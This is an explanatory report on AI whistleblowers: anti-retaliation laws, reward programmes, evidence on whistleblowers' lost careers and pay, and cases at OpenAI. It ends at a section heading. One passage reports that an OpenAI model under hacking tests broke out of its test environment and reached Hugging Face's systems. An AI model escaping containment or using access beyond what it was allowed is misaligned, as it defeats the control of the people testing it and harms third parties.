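# Financial rewards and legal protection for AI whistleblowers: can they offset the cost to a career?

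## What is an AI whistleblower, and why might one need money or protection?

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. AI whistleblowers report on companies that build artificial intelligence. Most of the public argument about them concerns the staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (Each law that regulates frontier developers sets its own threshold for who counts as one.)

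An employer may respond to a report with retaliation, which is harm done to a person because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or a lawsuit. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, also counts less visible acts, such as withheld promotions, reduced hours and even the threat of punishment. The person may then bear a career cost, meaning the pay, shares, promotion and future job offers lost through reporting. Shares are a large part of this cost because frontier developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that employees earn the right to keep only gradually, which is called vesting. Future offers may be lost through blacklisting, when other employers in an industry refuse to hire someone who has reported. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests that the social consequences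 of reporting may be serious in AI because the industry is so tight-knit.

Governments have two established ways of making up for such losses. Anti-retaliation laws forbid punishing whistleblowers and give those who are punished a remedy. Reward programmes pay people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. Ganz and Koch point out that legislators designed most of these rules for industries with familiar risks. It is far from settled whether the rules can offset the loss of a career in AI.

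### Who hears the report

Most people who object to something at work tell someone within the organisation and don't want the organisation to get bad publicity, according to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*. Ethical Systems prefers to call this "internal reporting", and observes that when organisations punish it, the bad practice typically gets worse until somebody goes outside. This report uses "whistleblower" for people who report internally or externally, since a company can dismiss someone for a memo to the board as easily as for a letter to a regulator.

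At an AI company, whistleblowing can be hard to distinguish from ordinary work, because safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack their own company's models to find weaknesses) raise problems as part of their job. Lawyers call this duty speech, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that the person was only doing their job and made no protected report.

A report to an authority goes to a regulator, a prosecutor, the police or a member of the legislature. The core example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the legal research institute LawAI, is an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the government. Legislators can add other recipients. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, mentions a company's board alongside a designated government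 body.

Anyone who speaks to a journalist or posts on social media has much weaker legal protection. Ganz and Koch want broader protection on almost every other point, but they do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States because doing so would have no precedent there. British law can protect public disclosure if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, acts reasonably and does not act for personal gain, according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* (April 2026). The worker must also meet one of several further conditions, such as having already told the employer or a regulator.

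Some people resign and publish a warning. Their employer can no longer dismiss them, but they usually give up any unvested shares and may be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticise the company. Such an agreement can cover even criticism based entirely on public facts. People who want to comply with a confidentiality agreement may also speak only in general terms, which gives authorities little to act on. Legal protection and financial rewards both depend on what a person discloses and to whom, so someone who publishes a resignation letter on a personal website may receive neither.

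How sure a whistleblower has to be can depend on whom they tell. A British worker who complains to their employer need not show that the information is substantially true, while one who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that it is. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that the British government is asking whether this stricter requirement deters people. Reward programmes are narrower still. A complaint to a manager or a call to a newspaper does not by itself earn a reward from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to an enforcement action, according to its notice *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* (2025).

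There are reasons to steer reports towards officials. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help other people reproduce it.

### Why governments need insiders

A regulator who wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid has few people to ask. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. Ganz and Koch add that the technology changes quickly and that few outsiders understand it or the culture of the companies that build it.

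Governments have other tools, such as safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration and incident reports. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. But from 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Companies write these documents themselves, however, and an employee can sometimes tell whether one is true when an official reading it cannot. Mandatory disclosure may therefore make insiders more useful to a government. Bullock and Arnold note that tips remain valuable even in securities trading, which regulators supervise closely and understand fairly well.

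In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. The invitation covers conduct that is unsafe but legal, although the powers Mondaq lists for acting on a complaint all concern breaches of some law.

### Dangers that break no law

A violation is an act that a law or regulation forbids, while a lawful danger is a serious risk that a company can create without breaking any rule. Many of the risks that employees of AI companies fear most are lawful dangers, which is why the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient.

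In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and told a government body. Breaking into another firm's computers is a crime, but running a test in a poorly secured environment may well not be, and the warning is only useful before the model breaks out.

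There are two reasons for preferring reports of violations to reports of danger. Employers and employees are normally free to agree on their own terms, and LawAI explains that the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies some interference with that freedom. A court can also judge a report of a violation against a fixed legal rule, whereas people can dispute how likely or serious a danger is. Some legislatures have accepted such disputes in order to hear about dangers early. US law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public and railway workers who report hazardous conditions. A few US states give private employees similar protection, and British law covers reports of dangers to health and safety.

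Even laws that protect reports of danger may cover only very large dangers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, protects reports of catastrophic risks. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discloses that a model can induce emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. Such a report would probably fall below California's threshold. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold, though Bullock and Arnold concede that it would probably leave out fears of highly speculative future harm, which include some of the gravest worries about AI. The bill was still pending in Congress in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In Britain, ministers are consulting until 8 January 2027 on several questions,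 including whether to add risks from AI to the list of reportable wrongs, as Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) describes.

Rewards depend much more strictly on violations, because the whistleblower's award is usually a percentage of the sanction. The sanction is the fine, penalty or repayment that an authority collects from a wrongdoer. At the SEC, awards range from 10% to 30% of the sanction, and only enforcement actions with more than $1 million in sanctions qualify. A company that has broken no law pays no sanction, so the whistleblower gets no award.

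Some programmes pay fixed sums instead, but still reward only reports of lawbreaking. The US Department of Justice has begun to offer $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about certain frauds, but only if they lead to criminal charges, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division's Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026). A legislature can widen the definition of a protected report to cover dangers that break no law. To reward such reports, it would need money that doesn't come from a wrongdoer, and someone would have to decide which warnings deserved it without relying on a finding of guilt.

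### Pay, protection and anonymity

A government can help a potential whistleblower by paying them, forbidding retaliation against them or concealing their identity. People often discuss these tools together, so an invented example helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a researcher called Hannah tests whether her company's new model can carry out cyberattacks. It succeeds in 31 of 100 attempts. Some weeks later, she reads the safety report the company published with the model, and the figure there is 3 in 100. Somebody counted only the attempts made with the safety filters on and didn't say so in the report. Four people have seen the raw results. Hannah tells her manager, who thanks her and does nothing.

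It is hard to say whether the misreporting is a violation. Bullock and Arnold discuss a very similar hypothetical and judge it "highly uncertain" whether the company broke the law. But they wrote before California enacted SB 53, which may make a false public statement about a serious risk illegal. We assume for now that it does.

Hannah would be paid only after an authority that runs a reward programme had taken up her information, won or settled a case and collected the money, which would take a long time. Under the SEC's rules, a sanction of $20 million would bring her between $2 million and $6 million, and a sanction of $900,000 would bring her nothing. The SEC could act only if the false figure also broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors. In some fields she could start the case herself through a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's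 behalf for a share of what is recovered. The great advantage of an award is that it doesn't depend on what happens to her career. If other developers quietly stop answering her emails, she still gets the money without having to prove why they stopped. But an award does nothing to keep her in her job in the meantime. Critics also worry that offering money for an act weakens the moral motive for it, an effect called crowding out. Beri and Baker take the worry seriously but think the benefits of paying outweigh it.

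An anti-retaliation law would help Hannah even if the authority never fined anyone. Under many such laws, she needs only to have reasonably believed what she reported, so she can be mistaken and still have a claim. If the company dismisses her, she can sue or file a complaint and may recover money or her old job. But she would have to connect the dismissal to her report, while the company blames a reorganisation or her performance. Her claim would also be mainly against the employer that punished her. If a rival never invites her to an interview, it gives no reasons, and she may never learn that she had grounds to sue. Because the remedy aims to restore what she lost, even a perfect one would leave her no better off than the three colleagues who saw the same results and kept quiet.

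Anonymity helps earlier than money or legal protection, because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it can't identify. Hannah could send her evidence through a lawyer or an online platform that hides her name, as Beri and Baker recommend. She could also give her name to an authority that keeps it confidential. The SEC does not disclose information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity, so a person can be paid without the employer learning who they are.

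But only four people saw the raw results, and Hannah has already complained to her manager, so an investigator's first question to the company might identify her. The British guidance also warns that anonymous reports are harder to investigate. Secrecy can undermine protection too. If the company dismisses her, her manager can claim that he never knew who had reported, and she would have to come forward to contest that. Beri and Baker note that some whistleblowers go public because retaliation is then easier to see and the employer may hesitate.

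Suppose instead that the company publishes the true figure, 31 in 100, and releases the model anyway with filters that Hannah knows anyone can get round. If no rule forbids the release, the company faces no sanction, so Hannah cannot receive a share of one. Whether the company may dismiss her for warning the government depends on where she works and on how large the danger must be for the law there to protect her. Anonymity still would not hide her very well, because there are only four people in the room.

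## What happens to the careers and reputations of people who report?

Almost everything researchers know about how reporting harms careers comes from outside AI, mostly from corporate fraud, the drug industry and public service in the United States. Many of the figures combine every kind of harm, from being snubbed by colleagues to losing a career, which makes it hard to decide what money or law could remedy. Dismissal, blacklisting, lower pay in later jobs, legal bills and illness can each occur without the others.

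### Losing the job

A much-quoted figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The three economists investigated who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, dropped those that were dismissed or settled for under $3 million, and read roughly 800 news articles on each remaining case. Companies almost never admit wrongdoing when they settle such suits, so some of the "frauds" may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

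Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26 (17%), more than auditors (16) or the SEC (10). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, which matches 14 out of 17, the person said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities. Some of the 14 may have kept a job of some kind, so the 82% isn't a dismissal rate. Of the other three, the finance chief of JDN Realty claimed to have lost $19 million, including legal costs and the loss of his job, and a senior finance executive at Rite Aid left the company a year later.

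Other samples show much lower figures for dismissal alone. Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, relying mainly on interviews and press reports. They found unjust dismissal in 20–30% of cases, harassment in 27–37% and some form of retaliation in 57–67%.

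These figures are ranges because the public record has gaps. Where Beri and Baker could not establish a fact, they counted the case as a "no" for the low figure and a "yes" for the high one. Seventeen of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and another three may have. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, helped those of 17–30% and made little or no difference to 23–40%. The ranges do not include sampling error, which is large with only 30 cases. It would stretch the lower figure for retaliation, 57%, to about 39–73%, even if the lists were a fair sample of whistleblowers, which they are not.

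Much higher figures come from a survey by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999), which Rothschild described in an interview with Joshi (*Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, 2005). Among 394 whistleblowers, 69% of those who reported internally and about 84% of those who reported externally lost their jobs, including people forced to resign or retire. Rothschild found her sample through a man who ran a support service for whistleblowers and had received nearly 1,000 calls after *Parade* magazine printed his toll-free number. People tend to call a support line when things are going badly, so these percentages probably overstate how often whistleblowers in general lose their jobs.

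A survey of the general population avoids that problem, because it doesn't rely on famous cases or on people who contacted a helpline. According to the New Zealand Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman survey participants raise job losses, bullying and harassment*, 29% of people who said they had reported serious wrongdoing at work claimed to have lost their job over it. A fifth said they were demoted, and more than half felt they had experienced retaliation. Nobody checked these claims, and New Zealand's employment law differs from America's. Still, the dismissal rate is close to Beri and Baker's. A rate of a quarter or a third seems a more plausible guess for people who report serious wrongdoing than anything near 80%, although the risk may well be higher for someone who exposes a large fraud under their own name.

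### Finding another one

Blacklisting is harder to count than dismissal because employers do not announce it. Researchers can instead count how many whistleblowers still work in their old industry some years later.

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 federal qui tam cases against drug makers that settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they reported, and the other four had come across the fraud in the normal course of their own business. After the settlement, only 2 of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs.

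It is less clear why the 20 left. Five insiders described being blacklisted. One had an interview for a post as national trainer and expected to be introduced to the staff, but security escorted them out of the vice-president's office. Another found a new job and lost it after their old company telephoned. Five mentioned losing their original job. For many of the other departures, there is no clear sign that the person was forced out, and the interviews cannot show how many people wanted to leave. Someone may not want to stay in pharmaceutical sales after secretly helping investigators for five years and then receiving a few million dollars.

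Dyck and colleagues give individual histories rather than a rate. Jim Alderson, who reported the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved through five towns in the next ten years. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not find other work and left his home town after threats and a break-in. James Bingham had been assistant treasurer of Xerox, and his lawyer in a wrongful dismissal suit said that he would "never get a job in Corporate America again", though the lawyer had an incentive to say so.

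The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees in the technology industry, puts the rate of blacklisting at 64%, citing an article in a DePaul University law journal. It puts the rate of job loss at 69%, the same as Rothschild's figure for internal reporters. A footnote in the law article *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* cites a study in which two-thirds of internal whistleblowers were blacklisted in their industries. These figures may all come from one survey of people who called the Maryland helpline, repeated from one law journal to the next. Until someone traces them to separate samples, it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

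*Retaliation for Whistleblowing*, a paper on re-employment, notes that researchers have hardly studied people who return to work after retaliation, and that courts and tribunals rarely order an employer to take a whistleblower back.

### Pay, lawyers and time

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell tried to estimate how much money people lose by reporting. They surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, mostly from the United States and Britain, and interviewed 58. Everyone had left their role because of what they disclosed, through dismissal, resignation or a move within the organisation. Income from employment fell for 67% of those who gave details. Across the group, reporting cost an average of £216,987 per person, or £24,817 a year. For those whose income fell, the average was £483,654, or £58,114 a year.

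Dividing the totals by the yearly figures suggests that the typical respondent had reported eight or nine years earlier and that the losses built up over that time. Outcomes also varied widely. If both averages cover the same respondents, the losses of the people whose income fell would by themselves push the overall average above £300,000. It can be as low as £217,000 only if the remaining third gained money overall. In that case, few respondents would have had a loss close to the average, and the gains would fit Beri and Baker's finding that reporting helps a minority of careers.

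Legal costs are difficult to separate from whistleblowers' other losses, because they often pay lawyers while they are earning less. The JDN Realty finance chief said he lost $19 million, and he recovered $2.3 million, about 12% of that, from his wrongful dismissal suit. At least eight of the insiders in the drug cases described their finances as devastated. One of them could not find work. He sold the house his children were using to attend school, then his own home, and also lost his cars and retirement savings.

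A dispute also takes time. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 40% had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosure, or about six months of full-time work. One of the drug-industry whistleblowers spent around 30 hours a week on the case for the first few years. *The costs and labour of whistleblowing*, a journal article by Kenny and Fotaki, argues that this unpaid labour uses up the time and money a person would need to rebuild a livelihood. On that view, part of the loss in later earnings comes from fighting the case and would occur even if no employer knew about it.

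### Illness and family life

Thirteen of the 26 people in the drug cases reported stress-related health problems, including shingles, panic attacks, insomnia and migraine. Six, all insiders, reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. In Rothschild's survey, 84% said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety, 69% a decline in physical health and 53% harm to family relations.

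Neither set of figures shows how ill these people would have been if they had kept quiet or kept their jobs. Discovering a fraud is stressful in itself, and so is a lawsuit. Whatever its cause, illness can make the other losses worse. Panic attacks make it harder to look for work, and an employer fighting a claim can use a history of mental illness to suggest that the report was unreliable.

### Where there was money to be had

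Everyone Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had received an award. These were the fortunate whistleblowers, so their experience is a fair test of whether a large payment makes people feel compensated. After lawyers' fees and tax, the awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million in 2009 dollars, with a median of $3 million. Five people received less than $1 million, and seven received more than $5 million.

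Most of them thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. One compared his award to winning the lottery, but another calculated that she would have been worth a lot more if she had stayed and taken stock options. They also complained about the delay, because cases took 4.9 years on average and up to nine, and people lost their income at the start but received the award only at the end. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest temporary financial or medical benefits for whistleblowers who are out of work during their case. They also propose that awards should reflect that insiders contribute more and suffer more than outsiders, which the law does not take into account.

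Twenty-two of the 26 still felt that their actions were important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons. All 26 said that money had not motivated them, and only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The rest had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had friends or family who urged them to sue. People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they did it for the money, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge. But if even half of these accounts are accurate, many people's careers begin to suffer before they know that an award exists.

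Dyck and colleagues found even larger awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million. Donald McLendon appears next to both $35 million awards in their list of cases, so the average may be based on only two people. A branch manager at Apria Healthcare received nothing from a fourth suit after the government declined to join it. Every one of these claimants had lost his job or seen his responsibilities cut, and a share of the sanction made some of them richer but did not prevent that initial harm.

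The prospect of a reward may have made employees more willing to accept the cost to their careers. Qui tam suits are mainly available where someone has defrauded the government, and the American government pays for a great deal of health care, so Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in health care (41%) and 19 of 135 elsewhere (14%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. They also tested some rival explanations. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud, and the difference remained after allowing for how hierarchical companies in each industry are. Nor was there a flood of weak claims, since a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries.

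The result still depends on seven cases, and other features of health care, such as a professional's sense of duty to patients, could help explain it. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos have since studied rewards more directly. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, led more employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before the Act and 13% of those that ended after it, but the later period included only five employee cases, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

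### Integrity or disloyalty

A manager considering a known whistleblower for a job can see someone who notices problems and will speak up even if it hurts them personally. A company with nothing to hide ought to want that, especially in a job such as auditing or safety testing. But the manager can also see someone who took a dispute over their bosses' heads. According to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), many people mistake reporting for disloyalty, and supervisors may feel it calls their own ability and integrity into question.

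The manager often can't check which reading is right. Qui tam complaints begin under seal (kept secret by the court), and it can take years for a settlement to suggest that the whistleblower had a point. In the meantime, the candidate is someone who left their last employer on bad terms, and a cautious manager with other good applicants can choose one of them.

How reporting affects a person's reputation seems to depend on who pays them. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 others in similar posts at the same publications. A year later, none of the 17 had moved to a worse job and 18% had moved to a better one, compared with 12% and 10% of their peers. Companies changed auditors in half of the 16 cases where the auditor exposed the fraud, but in about 15% of cases where someone else outside management did. The economists found no significant gain in new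 clients for these auditors to make up for the lost ones.

Readers buy newspapers partly for scandals, whereas a company hires its own auditor and can replace it. An employee looking for work is much closer to the auditor's position, because managers make the hiring decisions and are also the people whom whistleblowers report. Who does the hiring may also explain why seniority sometimes helps, since directors looking for a chief executive may value someone who exposes what the last management did. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, forced it to reveal its problems, resigned after a few months and was running another company within a year. Dyck and colleagues saw nothing similar among junior staff.

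Even honest employers may be reluctant to hire a whistleblower. In an experiment reported in *Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013), participants in groups could lie for personal gain, and other members of the group could report them, which led to a penalty. When the membership of the groups was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose whom to admit, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, and even groups in which nobody lied did so. Excluding these people helped dishonest groups to form, where lying was common and reporting had died out.

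The honest groups' response should worry a potential whistleblower, because they had no lies to hide and still preferred not to admit the person. Maybe people dislike being watched, or suspect that someone who reports others is quarrelsome. An experiment of this sort leaves out much of what matters in hiring, including the candidate's skills and the chance to explain what happened. But it does show that blacklisting needs no conspiracy, since a few dozen managers who each mildly prefer another candidate could close an industry to a whistleblower.

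### How far to trust the figures

The whistleblowers who are easy for researchers to find are not typical. Beri and Baker sampled only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something. A fifth of their cases come from intelligence agencies, where a leak can lead to prison. Kesselheim and colleagues could speak only to people who had won. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) dismissed their work as "really a summary of conversations with 26 people". That is true of any interview study, and it is a good reason not to apply the study's percentages to everyone who reports. The objection is weaker for a plain fact, such as whether a person still works for a drug company.

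Fame could bias the results in either direction. Newspapers are more likely to cover a case if the company treated the person appallingly, which would make whistleblowing look more dangerous than it is. But fame can also bring speaking fees and a second career. Beri and Baker give Erin Brockovich as an example of someone who benefited. She became well known for exposing pollution by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and received $2.5 million from the settlement, but she never worked for the utility and so had no career there to lose.

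Anonymous reporters are mostly missing from the data, and because they are harder to punish, their absence probably makes the average outcome look worse than it is. In 10 of the 27 employee cases collected by Dyck and colleagues (37%), the whistleblower's name never came out. (The paper's introduction gives 45%, but its list of cases supports the lower figure.) If we treat those ten as Beri and Baker treat their unknowns, the share who lost their job or had their duties changed ranges from 52% (14 of 27), if none of the ten did, to 89% (24 of 27), if all of them did. The familiar 82%, which counts only the 17 named employees, is near the top of that range. Secrecy did not always protect people in the drug cases, because some, like Hannah, had complained internally first and were obvious suspects.

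Kenny and colleagues surveyed only people who had left their role, so their figures show how much whistleblowers lose when they leave, but not how likely they are to leave. They recruited first through advocacy groups and then through respondents' own contacts. They suspect that this led them to understate the losses, because people with such contacts have more support than most. It could equally have led them to overstate the losses, if people whose lives have fallen apart are more likely to look for an advocacy group.

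Surveying a whole workforce avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers questioned 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit in the American Midwest, and 37% had reported some kind of wrongdoing in the previous year, according to the magazine CFO. INFORMS, the society that published the research, lists fairly mild punishments among those who experienced retaliation, such as a poor appraisal (15%), closer scrutiny (14%) and colleagues who stopped socialising with them (11%). But a survey of current employees leaves out anyone who has already lost their job there, so it is bound to understate the consequences.

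The lack of comparison groups is a more serious weakness. To measure how reporting affects a career, a researcher has to know what would have happened to the same person if they had kept quiet. Some whistleblowers would have lost their jobs anyway, because companies that commit large frauds often shrink or collapse, and honest employees who stayed silent lose their jobs too. Others had lost their jobs before they reported. Five of the 17 named cases in Dyck and colleagues' list involve a wrongful dismissal suit, and the economists could not tell whether the company had dismissed those people for complaining internally or whether they reported in revenge for the dismissal. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases.

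The career damage may also begin before any report, when someone refuses to take part in the misconduct. Eleven of the 26 people in the drug cases at first declined to join in the improper marketing, and the insiders among them saw their sales fall behind those of colleagues who took part. An anti-retaliation law might not cover that loss, and a study that compared these people with their successful colleagues would wrongly attribute all of it to the report.

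Rothschild and Miethe included 218 people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. This group could in principle serve as a comparison, but the rates of job loss and illness that Rothschild gave Joshi cover only the whistleblowers. A better study of employees, modeled on the study of journalists, would match each whistleblower with colleagues of the same rank and pay at the same company and follow them all through payroll or tax records for some years. Edirisinghe and colleagues (2025) describe a growing body of research on what happens after people report.

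Such a study would also have to account for the risks of staying silent. Avoiding legal liability was a likely motive in 35% of the named cases that Dyck and colleagues examined. Weston Smith, a vice-president at the health care company HealthSouth who exposed its fraud, received a 27-month prison sentence and had to pay $6.9 million. Dyck and colleagues count this among the consequences of whistleblowing, but the sentence was for his part in the fraud, and he might have received a longer one if somebody else had reported it first.

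## What have AI employees risked and lost by speaking out?

Employees of frontier AI developers can lose their jobs and reputations, as whistleblowers at drug companies did, but AI employees usually hold far more of their wealth in their employer's shares. The well-known AI cases are few, and most come from OpenAI. They range from objecting internally to a product to resigning in public, and in every dismissal the company and the employee disagree about the reason.

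### Salary, shares and the next job

Dismissed employees lose their salary at once, but for many AI researchers the salary is the smaller part of their pay. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Total holdings can be much larger. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees together reportedly held shares worth $232 billion when the company joined the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, but people who joined when the shares were cheap presumably hold most of the total, so a typical employee probably owns less.

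Employees who are dismissed or resign normally lose their unvested shares. Suppose that Hannah, the researcher who found the false figure in her company's safety report, received shares worth $4 million when she joined, vesting evenly over four years. After eighteen months, $1.5 million of the grant has vested and $2.5 million has not, at the original share price. If the price has since doubled, she would lose $5 million by being dismissed, more than the whole grant was worth when she joined.

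A rival developer could make up for much of a whistleblower's lost equity with a large grant of its own shares, although she would get them at today's price and miss their earlier growth. Her loss therefore depends heavily on whether another developer will hire her, and very few companies train frontier models.

Employees own their vested shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and it decides when to hold one and who may take part. This gives the company power over people who left years ago. OpenAI's staff were still in this position in October 2026, when *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) described a stock-market listing as only "potential".

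A stock market listing gives a company less leverage over employees who own its shares. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), and its employees can now sell theirs on the open market in stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

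Former employees also face limits on selling their shares early, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. But those limits lift in stages based on dates and financial results, not on what they have said about the company since leaving.

Being able to sell shares creates a new difficulty for a potential whistleblower. American insider-trading rules forbid people to sell on the basis of important information that the public lacks, and an employee has to set up a trading plan before learning any such information. A researcher who discovers that a model is much more dangerous than the company has admitted may have this kind of information. If she sells before reporting it, the company can accuse her of profiting from inside knowledge, but reporting it first may push down the price of the shares she still holds.

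### The exit agreements at OpenAI

In the spring of 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He also said he had given up shares to be free to criticise OpenAI.

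That May, the news site Vox explained why he had faced such a choice. OpenAI gave departing employees sixty days to sign a general release. If they refused, the company could cancel their vested equity, which was held as units entitling them to part of the company's profits. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbade people to reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales where they might sell their units.

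Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the New York Times put their value at roughly $1.7 million.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause should never have been in its documents and he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that granted these powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, so Kokotajlo could keep the shares he had been ready to lose. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides. The agreements also led to a complaint to the SEC that summer.

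Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested shares. A company does not need to carry out such a threat if nearly everyone signs. The people who signed and kept quiet do not appear in any list of cases, but the agreement may have mattered more to two or three of them than to Kokotajlo, who spoke anyway.

Kokotajlo's standing rose after he left. He founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, and its 2025 scenario of how the technology might develop reached a very wide audience. Jan Leike, who had led the team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems, also did well. When he resigned in May 2024, he publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Anthropic hired him before the end of the month.

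### An alleged leak and an open letter

Two researchers on Leike's team had left less willingly. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information.

In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members about OpenAI's poor defenses against espionage. By his account, the supposed leak was a planning document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed many of his later claims. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most. Aschenbrenner admits sending the document, so the dispute is about whether doing so was a serious breach or a pretext for removing him.

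Aschenbrenner then published a long, much-discussed essay on the future of AI and started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

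Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there withheld their names, and the only current employee of any developer to sign openly worked at Google DeepMind. The letter asked for a change of policy and reported no particular wrongdoing, yet some signatories still thought it too dangerous to sign under their own names.

By 2026 many more people were willing to sign such letters. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that over a thousand staff members at leading AI companies signed one in July that year calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of frontier developers' employees, in a post that the blog thezvi reproduces. A company could not easily fire a tenth of its research staff, and signing a letter about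 policy discloses no secrets. Someone who reports a specific problem that only four people know about is easier to fire and has to disclose confidential information.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

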